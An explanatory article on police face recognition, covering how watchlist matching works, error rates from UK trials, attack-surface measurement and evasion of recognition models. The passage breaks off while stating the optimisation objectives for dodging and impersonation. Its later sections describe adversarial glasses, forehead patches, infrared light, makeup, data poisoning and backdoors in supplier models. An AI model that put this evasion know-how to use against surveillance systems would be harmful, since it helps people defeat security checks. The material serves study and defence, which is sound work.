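# Face recognition in surveillance: how machine learning widens the attack surface

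## How face recognition works in surveillance

Face recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. The same basic method unlocks phones, checks travellers at passport gates and, when connected to surveillance cameras, searches crowds for particular people. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) date the first successful system to the 1960s and attribute the accuracy of recent systems to abundant data and deep learning, a form of machine learning that trains large neural networks.

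An ordinary camera network only records, and somebody has to watch the footage to learn who is in it. With a face recognition model attached, the network can pick out known people within seconds, among thousands of passers-by an hour. The model also gives attackers a new target. Anyone who can influence the image it receives, the photographs it learned from or the records it searches may be able to change the names it returns. Following one person past a camera helps show where such interference is possible.

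### From the camera to the officer

A woman walks down a shopping street towards a police van fitted with cameras. Before the van arrived, the police compiled a watchlist, the set of enrolled people the system searches for. The software has already converted each of their photographs into a template, a list of numbers that a model computes from a face image and stores for comparison. Templates are also called embeddings or faceprints. The software now has to convert an image of the woman's face in the same way while she walks.

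A face detector scans the video frames and draws a box around each face it finds. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to bring the face into a standard frontal position. A neural network turns the aligned image into a template. The system compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If the highest score is above the threshold, the system reports a match and alerts the officers. Otherwise, it sends no alert. In London's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, the police deleted the image when there was no match, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

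A face that the detector misses never reaches the later steps. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives an example. Mansfield tested NEC's NeoFace, the software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. On one test day in Cardiff, the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. The replacement camera captured faces that were smaller and turned further from the camera, and recognition stayed well below its earlier level until the testers reran the video with looser detector settings. Looser settings also raised recognition in London, but some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more likely to match the wrong person.

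After an alert, an operator compares the street image with the watchlist photograph, and officers decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* states the rule that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it, but wrongful arrests show that such review has limits.

### How a network learns to compare faces

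A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start of training the weights are more or less random, so the templates are useless. The developers then feed in photographs of many thousands of people, each labeled with the person's identity.

One common training method takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The network computes a template for each. The training program checks whether the first template is closer to the same person's second template than to the other person's, by at least a set margin. If it isn't, the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After very many of these corrections, templates of the same person end up close together even when light, expression and angle differ, and templates of different people end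 up further apart.

The network learns which patterns of pixels distinguish the people in its training photographs, without developers specifying which facial features to use. These patterns may differ from the features a human observer would look at. They also help distinguish people who weren't in the training photographs, so the police can add a person to a watchlist with a single photograph and no further training.

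Many systems measure closeness by cosine similarity. A template can be treated as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the template has numbers, often several hundred. The cosine similarity of two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the arrow *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, two at right angles score 0 and two in opposite directions score −1. With templates of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. Commercial products often report scores on their own scales, so a threshold of 0.60 in one product may not be equivalent to 0.60 in another.

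### Verification, identification and searches after the event

A passport gate performs verification, a single comparison between the traveller's face and the passport photograph to check a claimed identity. The traveller wants the system to work and stands still for it. A street camera performs identification, a one-to-many comparison in which the person has claimed no identity. If the watchlist has 10,000 images, the system makes 10,000 comparisons for each passer-by, and each comparison could produce a false match.

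Identification can be live, as with the police van, or retrospective. In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a still image, for instance from a shop's camera, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a database. British police also use a method between the two, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches immediately. The retrospective and phone searches that Mansfield tested used no threshold. Without one, a search returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, and the operator chooses among them. Researchers told the UK Parliament that in legal and forensic uses, too, human operators select from candidate lists and make the final decision. The Home Office describes Britain's new national retrospective service in similar terms.

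In Mansfield's test, both kinds of search ranked the right person first every time, against a database of about 178,000 images. But the photographs were favourable, because the test staff or the volunteers themselves took them and generally took a second one when the first was blurred or the eyes were shut. Stills from surveillance cameras are often much worse.

### Two kinds of error

Live identification can go wrong in two ways. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that wrongly return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that fail to return them. Police reports usually give the detection rate instead, which is the share of listed people the system detects, so a detection rate of 89% means a false negative identification rate of 11%.

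No threshold avoids all errors, because some pairs of images of the same person score lower than some pairs of different people. Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also loses some true ones. In Mansfield's retrospective searches, the highest score for two different people, excluding a pair of identical twins, was 0.653. Thirteen of about 4,000 searches gave the correct person a lower score than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes.

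For the live test, Mansfield recruited 405 people from agencies for acting extras and from the police cadets, and sent them through the crowd at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. Mansfield then compared the recorded video with a watchlist of 178,000 custody images, about twenty times larger than any the police had used, to produce enough false matches to count. At NEC's default threshold of 0.60, the system detected people on the watchlist on 89% of their walks. It produced twelve false positives in about 4,000 walks by people who were not on the list, a rate of 0.30%. Because the false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, Mansfield divided it by 17.8 to estimate a rate of 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000, for a watchlist of 10,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on twelve false positives from seven people.

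### A crowd of 50,000

Even if a system falsely matches only one person in 6,000, many of its alerts can be wrong when few people in the crowd are on the watchlist. Suppose that 50,000 people pass the cameras and that 10 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The system should detect 89% of the 10, which makes about 9 true alerts. It should also set off false alerts for 0.017% of the other 49,990 people, which makes 8 or 9. About half of the alerts would then point to the wrong person, even though the system is right about almost everyone, because people who aren't on the watchlist vastly outnumber those who are.

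Applied to the same crowd, the other settings in Mansfield's test show what the threshold does:

| Threshold | Listed people detected | False positive identification rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 9.4 | 32 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 8.8 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 8.5 | 7 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.017% | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 8.2 | under 2 |
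| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 7.9 | under 2 |

A second product performed similarly. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applied Corsight's software to the same 2022 videos. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the detection rate was 89% and the false positive rate was again 0.017%, this time with a watchlist of 18,000. Lowering the threshold to 45 raised detection to 94% and false positives to 1 in 830. At the lower thresholds, both products wrongly matched Black participants significantly more often than others. At 0.60 for the first product and 55 for Corsight's, there were too few false matches to establish a difference.

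Operators now report far fewer false alerts than the 0.60 setting would predict. The Metropolitan Police reported ten from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, eight of them involving people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A rate of 0.017% would have meant about 500. A higher threshold probably explains much of the gap. The force now sets it at 0.64, with watchlists of mostly 17,000 to 18,700 images, according to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log that runs to 16 October. At Oxford Circus on 23 July, an estimated 50,465 people passed, almost exactly the crowd in the example. The system raised 12 alerts, of which the force recorded 11 as confirmed true, one as true but unconfirmed and none as false. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026)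 lists a similar day in December 2025, with 40,766 faces, a watchlist of 9,233, 15 alerts and none recorded as false.

The Metropolitan Police calculates its false alert rate by dividing false alerts by all faces seen. In Barking on 27 January 2026, the logged rate was 0.006%, although one alert in ten was wrong. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more to an officer who has just received an alert.

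The logs also don't include false negatives, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. If the 79% detection rate that Mansfield measured at a threshold of 0.64 held at Oxford Circus, 12 true alerts would imply that about 15 people on the watchlist were in the crowd and the system missed about three of them.

Only a controlled test can measure such misses, and it is usually a zero-effort test, in which nobody tries to fool the system. Mansfield's test was of this kind. Participants were told to walk normally through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones. They could wear hats and sunglasses, and some did because it was sunny, but none had a reason to avoid recognition. Mansfield notes that some people in a real crowd do hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, and that the study concerned only the faces the system processed.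 Conditions were also favourable, with bright weather and watchlist photographs taken the same day or the day before. Even so, detection fell from 91% to 85% when the street was crowded. The 89% therefore describes people who behave like any other pedestrian. It is not an estimate for a wanted person who practises evasion, which means altering what the system is shown so that its answer is wrong.

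### The scale of use in 2026

London's Metropolitan Police logged more than 250 live facial recognition deployments between January and mid-October 2026. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the technology in the year to September 2025. The force is moving from vans to fixed cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that a six-month pilot in Croydon had led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, and that cameras would follow in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Results vary by location. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) describes a trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces for £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

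On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across SmartView, the city's public camera network. The network will also monitor crowds and read licence plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports a target of 60,000 cameras by 2028. The police told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that officers would review whatever the system flags and that the force would keep personal data for six months at most (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

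In the United States, the largest official programme is at the border. A Department of Homeland Security rule in force since 26 December 2025 allows officers to photograph all non-citizens who enter or leave the country, for comparison with government records. In mainland China, rules from the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, in force since June 2025, require organisations to register with the authorities once they store face data on 100,000 people.

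## What an attack surface is and how machine learning enlarges it

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can control the system, put data into it or take data out of it. For the police van on the shopping street, these include the camera lens, the link from the camera to the computer, the watchlist and the device that shows alerts to officers. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary software, but it is also useful for listing what a face recognition model adds to a camera network.

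### Surface, vulnerability, vector, threat and risk

Suppose a wanted man puts on patterned glasses, walks past the van and sets off no alert because the pattern stops the model from matching his face. The lens is part of the attack surface, since anyone on the pavement can put an image into the system through it. The model's response to the pattern is a vulnerability. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines a vulnerability as behaviour that departs from the software's specification and that an attacker can exploit. This definition fits a neural network badly, because nobody can write a specification of which pixels belong to which person. *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences* (Roberts, 2006) uses a wider definition that also covers design features that weaken security.

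Roberts defines an attack vector as the channel, mechanism or path that an attacker uses, which here means the glasses and the route through the lens to the model. A threat is the possibility of an attack, while risk also depends on the consequences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. The same glasses pose a greater risk if the man is planning a bombing than if he has missed a court date.

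Operators can often change one of these without changing the others. Retraining the model might fix its weakness to the pattern but would leave the lens just as exposed. Disconnecting a remote-access link would shrink the attack surface even if the link had no known flaw. A large attack surface therefore does not prove that a system has many vulnerabilities, as Manadhata and Wing point out.

### How to measure an attack surface

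Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting the opportunities for attack in a program instead of its bugs. They compared seven versions of Windows by counting features that attackers had often used, with weights chosen from their own expertise. Manadhata and Wing later replaced much of this judgement with a formal model, which counts three kinds of resource:

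- Methods are the pieces of a program's code that receive data from outside or send data out.
- Channels are the connections through which an outsider reaches the program, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are stored data that both the program and an outsider can reach, such as files and database records. An attacker who writes to a file that the program later reads has put data into the program without connecting to it.

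Each resource has a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. In their software measurements, a method's damage potential depends on its privileges, because an attacker who takes over a method gains the same privileges. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. The measurement consists of three separate sums, where *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort:

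(Σ *d*/*e* over all methods, Σ *d*/*e* over all channels, Σ *d*/*e* over all untrusted data items)

For example, with hypothetical values of 6 for damage potential and 2 for effort, a method contributes 3 to the first sum. If a careless update halves the effort, the method contributes 6.

Manadhata and Wing prove that adding resources to a system increases the number of possible attacks, if everything else stays the same. Every sequence of actions that could attack the old version can still attack the new one, and at least one new sequence uses the added resource. They also prove that if the list of resources stays the same but one of them becomes more damaging or easier to reach, attackers have at least as many possible attacks as before.

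Their evidence from real software supports the measure. ProFTPD, a file server designed to be more secure than the older Wu-FTPD, had the smaller sum for methods. Most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs reduced the measurement. Several computer worms failed to infect some versions of Windows because those versions had a smaller attack surface.

The measure has limits that matter for cameras. The numbers for damage and effort are partly subjective. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and leave out the attacker's skill and money. They also show that the sums can mislead. In their example, a system with 1,000 entry points that each weigh 1 has a larger measurement than one with a single entry point that weighs 999, although the first is intuitively safer.

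The measurement also does not estimate risk, which is the consequence of each event multiplied by its probability, added up over all events. Manadhata and Wing set every probability to 1, because nobody can predict which parts of a program will have a flaw.

Applying the measure to cameras also requires a broader definition of damage. Someone who fools a face recognition model gains no privileges on the computer, so the damage has to include a missed suspect or a wrongful stop. Effort can still be measured by the access rights an attacker needs, and standing in front of a street camera requires none.

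### One station in three versions

A hypothetical railway station upgrades its security twice. At first, a guard watches live screens and the system saves nothing. Then the station adds a recorder so staff can also watch footage after an incident. Finally, it adds face recognition and a watchlist. Each version keeps everything from the one before. The table shows what each step adds in a typical installation.

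| | Guard at live screens | Recording | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Display of live video | Saving, playback, export and deletion | Face detection, template computation, enrolment, search and alerts |
| Channels | Links from the cameras to the control room | Link to the recorder, remote access for investigators | Links to the watchlist database and officers' devices, software updates from the supplier |
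| Stored data | None | Footage | Watchlist photographs, templates, model weights, threshold and alert records |
| What a person in front of the lens can influence | What the guard sees | What investigators see later | Which name, if any, the system reports |

If a surveillance system records video, a thief can steal the footage and a dishonest employee can delete it. Adding face recognition means storing more data, including the threshold, which is the similarity score a face must reach to count as a match. An attacker who could raise this one number far enough would stop the system from reporting anyone. Roberts lists changing system parameters as one way to attack a biometric system.

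The last row of the table shows a different kind of growth. The lens is present in all three versions, so face recognition adds no new point there, but the same image can now do more damage. It can hide a person from an automatic search of a long watchlist, or send officers after a stranger. Standing in front of the lens takes the same effort as before, so if the damage potential rises from 1 to 3, again in invented numbers, the contribution of the lens triples.

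### Eight points of attack

In 2001, Ratha, Connell and Bolle, three researchers at IBM, identified eight points at which an attacker can interfere with a biometric system. They used fingerprints as their example but applied the analysis to other biometrics too. Their points, which Roberts reproduces in a diagram, correspond to these parts of a street system:

1. At the camera, the attacker presents a false or altered face, such as a mask.
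2. Between the camera and the software, the attacker substitutes an old image for the live one.
3. In the network that computes templates, the attacker makes the software produce a template of the attacker's choosing.
4. Between that network and the matching software, the attacker changes the template.
5. In the matching software, the attacker forces a high or low similarity score.
6. In the watchlist database, the attacker changes the stored templates.
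7. Between the database and the matching software, the attacker changes a stored template on its way.
8. At the output, the attacker overrides the decision, for instance to suppress an alert.

Only the first point is open to any passer-by. The other seven require some access to the equipment or the network, and Roberts suggests that they may be the greater risk, even though fake biometrics get most of the publicity. The usual digital protections, such as encryption and digital signatures, are also of little use at the first point, because they can show that nobody changed an image after it left the camera, but a mask changes the image before that.

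Other researchers have counted differently. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), in *Biometrics 101*, list eleven points in a diagram that also includes enrolment, the process that puts people into the database. Roberts describes a later framework with twenty. The higher counts come from dividing the systems more finely and including more of their surroundings, such as administrators and the wider computer network, so they do not by themselves mean that the systems had become easier to attack. Counts of attack points can be used to compare two systems only if the same person draws both diagrams in the same way.

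### What is particular to machine learning

All eight points could exist in a biometric system whose programmers had written every rule by hand. Machine learning makes some of these points harder to defend and adds others that are not in the 2001 diagram.

A surveillance camera feeds whatever is in front of it into an automatic decision, so the scene is untrusted input. Programmers have long treated text that strangers type into a website as untrusted and checked it before use. For example, a website can reject a date of birth that contains letters. A street camera has no equivalent test, because people may legitimately wear almost anything and any arrangement of light and colour is a valid image. Faces, clothes and posters all reach the model as pixels, which it converts into a score before any person has looked. Evasion changes the pixels so that the score crosses the threshold.

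The decision rule also comes from data that nobody has fully inspected. A neural network's rule lies in weights learned from training photographs, so a reviewer cannot read it like a rule written by a programmer. Anyone who can change some of those photographs or their identity labels may be able to change the rule. The training data therefore belong to the attack surface, even if the developers collected them years before the police bought the software. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate the internet data that developers use for large-scale training. The diagram of eight points omits such attacks because it begins with a finished system.

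Camera operators usually buy a trained face recognition model from a supplier, who may have started from somebody else's model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that relying on pre-trained models makes an organisation more exposed to corrupted training data and to hidden functions in the components. Customers of ordinary software also depend on their suppliers, but an expert with access to the source code can search it for hidden instructions. With a neural network, even the supplier can't read the rules directly. Testing the model on ordinary faces won't reveal a backdoor that makes it fail only when a particular trigger appears. A flaw in a popular model can also affect many customers. One in NEC's software, for example, could have affected both the London and the South Wales police.

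### NIST's classification of attacks

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, published in March 2025, covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and predictive AI, which includes face recognition. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive AI by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, can do and knows.

An attack can take place during training or after deployment. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extract private information from it. An attack on a watchlist search could make the software too slow to use, let a wanted person pass without an alert, or reveal to an outsider whose photographs trained the model.

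Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. An attacker may also have query access, the ability to submit inputs and observe the answers. The remaining one, called label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training photographs but not the names attached to them.

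| Attack | Stage | Goal | Main capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Wrong answers | Control of inputs, or query access |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Wrong answers about a few chosen cases | Control of training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Wrong answers when the trigger appears | Control of training data and inputs |
| Availability poisoning | Training | System unavailable | Control of training data or the model |
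| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | System unavailable | Query access |
| Data reconstruction | Deployment | Private information | Query access |

An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers use white-box attacks to test how a system would perform in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to query it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

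A passer-by has very limited query access to a police camera, because they can't see the system's scores, only whether an officer approaches. An attacker who could experiment on a copy of the same product would learn much more, which is one reason selling a model to many customers matters for security.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves attacks on the computers that run the model to traditional cybersecurity. Adler (2007) makes the same division in a chapter on biometric systems, noting that these systems run on servers and are therefore exposed to viruses and other attacks on modern computers. Copying the watchlist database, for example, is ordinary data theft, even though the templates in it exist only because of the model. To describe the full attack surface, an operator needs the eight points for the installed system, NIST's categories for the model's training and use, and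 the usual list of weaknesses in computers and networks.

### Adding face recognition to someone else's cameras

The attack surface can grow without any change to the cameras. Flock, an American company, sells police forces cameras that read the number plates of passing vehicles, and has said that it will not add face recognition to its devices. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock Cameras*, reported on 29 September that another company, VIDIZMO, was offering face recognition through its own platform. In May, a VIDIZMO salesperson emailed a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, offering a platform that would combine Flock's data with footage from officers' body-worn cameras and let investigators search all of it by face, vehicle or object.

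VIDIZMO's website advertised face recognition on Flock footage, but its chief executive told Koebler that the company had not yet run it on such footage or built the tool to export the footage. The chief executive also said that a police force could import clips it had exported under its own authorised access, and that Flock had been neither involved nor informed. The Johnson City police said that they did not take a call with the company.

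*Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes this layer as a way to add identification downstream of a plate reader. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the import would be a new channel, the face search a new method, and the copied clips and library of enrolled faces new stored data. People walking past the camera would also become possible inputs to a face search, although the camera itself would be unchanged.

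Flock could not have included these additions in an assessment of its own product. Manadhata and Wing define a system's attack surface relative to its environment, which includes the other systems it exchanges data with. A security review of a camera network is therefore out of date as soon as somebody connects its footage to new software. A police force that buys such an add-on would have to assess the combination, because neither supplier is responsible for all of it.

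### Bad light, a scarf and a stolen camera

A camera that produces dark, useless images after sunset has failed, but nobody has attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy, along with inaccuracy and other design flaws that occur without an adversary. Yet an attacker can cause a similar failure on purpose. Roberts counts heat, dust and strobe lights among the means of a denial-of-service attack, which stops a system from working. The lens is part of the attack surface whether or not anyone interferes with it, but bad light is an attack only when someone causes or exploits it to defeat the system.

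Whether covering the face with a scarf counts as an attack also depends on intention. *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a report by the European Union's police agency, Europol, follows the international standard in defining a presentation attack as a presentation made with the goal of interfering with the system. The standard distinguishes an impostor, who wants the system to recognise a particular other person, from an identity concealer, who wants to avoid a match with their own record. A wanted woman who pulls up her scarf to hide from the camera is an identity concealer. If she pulls it up because of the cold, she isn't attacking the system, even though the camera receives the same image and the system may still fail to recognise her.

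An operator can't count evasion attempts from face images alone, because the images don't show why someone is wearing a scarf. The operator can still measure how often scarves cause the software to miss a match, which is useful whether or not the wearer meant to evade recognition. That rate doesn't show what happens when people choose a disguise by studying the model.

A thief who removes a camera takes control of part of the system without putting any data into it. Roberts treats physical damage and loss of power as crude denial-of-service attacks that operators usually notice quickly. All three versions of the station are open to this kind of theft, so face recognition doesn't make the loss of the camera itself any worse. But if the camera computes templates on board, the thief may also get the model and some of the watchlist, which makes the camera a point where data can leave the system.

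### The objection that guards can be fooled too

One might object that machine learning replaces one attack surface with another rather than enlarging it. People can also get past a human guard with a disguise, a distraction or a bribe, and nobody has fully inspected the experiences that taught the guard whom to suspect.

The objection would hold for a station that dismissed its guards when it bought the software. The theorem about added resources applies only when the new system keeps everything the old one had. If the software replaces the guards, each version of the station has some points of attack that the other lacks, and the theorem doesn't establish which has the larger attack surface.

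Police deployments usually keep people in the process, but only to check alerts and act on them. An attacker who wants the police to stop the wrong person must get past both the software and the reviewer, while one who wants to stay unrecognised has to fool only the software, because reviewers never see a face that produced no alert. The objection is therefore stronger for missed matches, where the software works alone unless an officer happens to recognise the person.

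The comparison with a guard is incomplete because no guard could compare every passer-by with 10,000 photographs. Europol makes a similar point about searching recorded footage for a suspect, which software can do when a person would need days. Someone who evades the software often only regains the anonymity that everybody had before the station installed it. In that case, the larger attack surface reduces the benefit of the new system without making the station less secure than it was before.

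Theft of stored data can leave people worse off than before face recognition was introduced, because a thief can copy a watchlist with all its templates but not a guard's memory of faces. The training data and the supplier's updates also have no close equivalent in a control room that relies on guards, and an attacker may be able to reach them from another country.

Software is also more uniform than people. A disguise that fools one guard may not fool the next, but cameras that run the same model with the same settings all apply the same rule. This helps an attacker who has found a weakness, but it also helps a buyer, who can run thousands of test faces through the model before installing it. Bolle and colleagues considered such testing an important advantage of biometrics. They also wrote that no comparable error probability could be determined for human observation, but an experimenter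 could estimate one by sending disguised volunteers past guards and counting the mistakes. Without such an experiment at the same site, with the same disguises, there is little basis for claiming that either the guard or the software is easier to fool.

A larger attack surface gives an attacker more places to act, but the risk to a station also depends on how often those attacks succeed and how much harm they do. Europol cautions that most biometric vulnerabilities reported by academic researchers are still at the laboratory testing stage.

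## Evasion: how an altered appearance changes the system's answer

The best-known demonstration of evasion is *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). Three of the researchers wore glasses with a pattern printed on the frames, and face recognition models that had identified them correctly without the glasses misidentified them as other people.

### Dodging, impersonation and detection avoidance

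Dodging aims to stop the system from recognising a person as themselves, while impersonation aims to make it recognise them as a particular other person. Detection avoidance aims to stop the software from finding any face or person in the image.

At the police van, the software still draws a box around a dodger's face and computes a template, but the score stays below the threshold and the officers get no alert. An impersonator triggers an alert under someone else's name. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker could confuse the police by making cameras in several distant places report the same person at once. They also note that people without criminal intent might dodge to protect their privacy.

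On a street, neither dodging nor detection avoidance triggers an alert. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two can have different results at an entrance gate. Some gates open only after the system has found a face and checked that it is not on a blocklist, so a person with no detectable face stays outside. Wang and colleagues consider dodging harder than detection avoidance because the face must remain detectable but become unrecognisable. In their laboratory, glasses shone an invisible infrared laser into a camera 20 to 60 cm away. Strong light made the face undetectable. In a test without prior calculation, only 18 of 190 light settings on average led to dodging.

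Sharif and colleagues also tried to hide faces from a detector, but only by editing image files. They used 20 photographs and the Viola-Jones detector, the most popular one at the time. Changing pixels on the face hid 19 of the 20 faces, but often visibly damaged the picture. After they added accessories such as a wig, glasses and a winter hat to the images, much smaller changes hid all 20. Such results may not hold when the detector changes. An older study had shown that light-emitting glasses defeated the detectors of their day, but when Wang, Liu and colleagues ran pictures from that study through two newer detectors, both found the faces.

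### Disguises and calculated patterns

A scarf over the mouth hides information the model would have used, while an adversarial example contains misleading information calculated with the help of a model. Both can lower a similarity score, so researchers need to compare them to tell how much the calculation contributes.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) added a patch to the forehead in digital photographs and counted how often the altered face no longer matched another picture of the same person. They tested the patch on two well-known recognition models, ArcFace and FaceNet, but used only ArcFace to calculate its pattern.

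| Patch on the forehead | Matches lost, ArcFace | Matches lost, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Calculated pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the effect against ArcFace came from the calculated pattern, but most of the effect against FaceNet came from a piece of someone else's forehead. The 86.4% against FaceNet is therefore weaker evidence for the calculated pattern than it seems.

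Presentation attacks include disguises, calculated patterns, printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, a 2026 paper on clothing and accessories, adds makeup to the list and reports that high-quality makeup can let the wearer impersonate someone else. A makeup artist can create such an attack without any calculation by copying the other person's features by eye.

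An adversarial example made by editing an image file is not a presentation attack, because the attacker shows nothing to the camera. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) also places electromagnetic interference outside the standard's definition of a presentation attack. The 2016 glasses are both an adversarial example and a presentation attack, because the researchers calculated the pattern and then wore it in front of a camera.

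### Why adversarial examples exist

Changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on simple addition. A unit in a neural network multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the image, *w* the weights and *η* (eta) a small change to the image, then:

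*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*

The last term is the effect of the change. Suppose the image consists of *n* numbers, the weights have an average size of *m*, and the attacker may change each number by at most *ε* (epsilon). If the attacker raises every number with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every number with a negative weight by *ε*, the small effects add up to *ε* × *m* × *n*.

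A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose brightness is measured from 0 to 1, each weight has size 0.01, and each number changes by 0.004, which is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If all the changes push the output in the same direction, it moves by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.015. This is why a model can cope with a grainy picture and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that somebody has deliberately altered.

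The explanation assumes that the whole network behaves much like one weighted sum between the original image and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this assumption, reporting that the two images lay in different linear regions of the network and that its output changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Changes adding up over many inputs may still be part of the cause, but they can't fully explain the behavior of the networks in that test.

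In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause lies in the training data. They argue that photographs contain patterns, which they call non-robust features, that people don't notice. These patterns help to predict the right label on ordinary images, but a small change can easily reverse them.

To test the idea, they slightly altered ordinary photographs so that a trained model misclassified them, then labelled each one with the model's wrong answer. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these photographs alone. It did well on normal, correctly labelled photographs, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the categories. If face recognition models learn in the same way, some of what they use to tell people apart is invisible to an officer looking at the same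 picture.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite a researcher who built some that don't use these features.

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by making features share units. The sharing does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active together, but an attacker can slightly activate many at once so that their small disturbances add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units. More sharing generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the sharing. They could test only the second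 effect in a full-sized image classifier, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition there directly.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the last two explanations: a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, so the remaining ones have less need to share units. The paper still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. The main experiments used handwritten digits, everyday objects or artificial data, so they apply to face recognition only by analogy. The attacker's calculation works whichever explanation is right.

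### The mathematics of evasion

The models in the 2016 experiment worked differently from a police watchlist. Each had a fixed list of people and gave every person on the list a probability. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The loss for an identity is low when the model gives that person a high probability. Sharif and colleagues turned this number into two objectives for the attacker:

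- Impersonation: choose the change *r* that makes loss(*f*(*x* + *r*), target) as low as possible.
- Dodging: choose the change *r* that makes loss(*f*(*x* + *r*), self) as high as possible.

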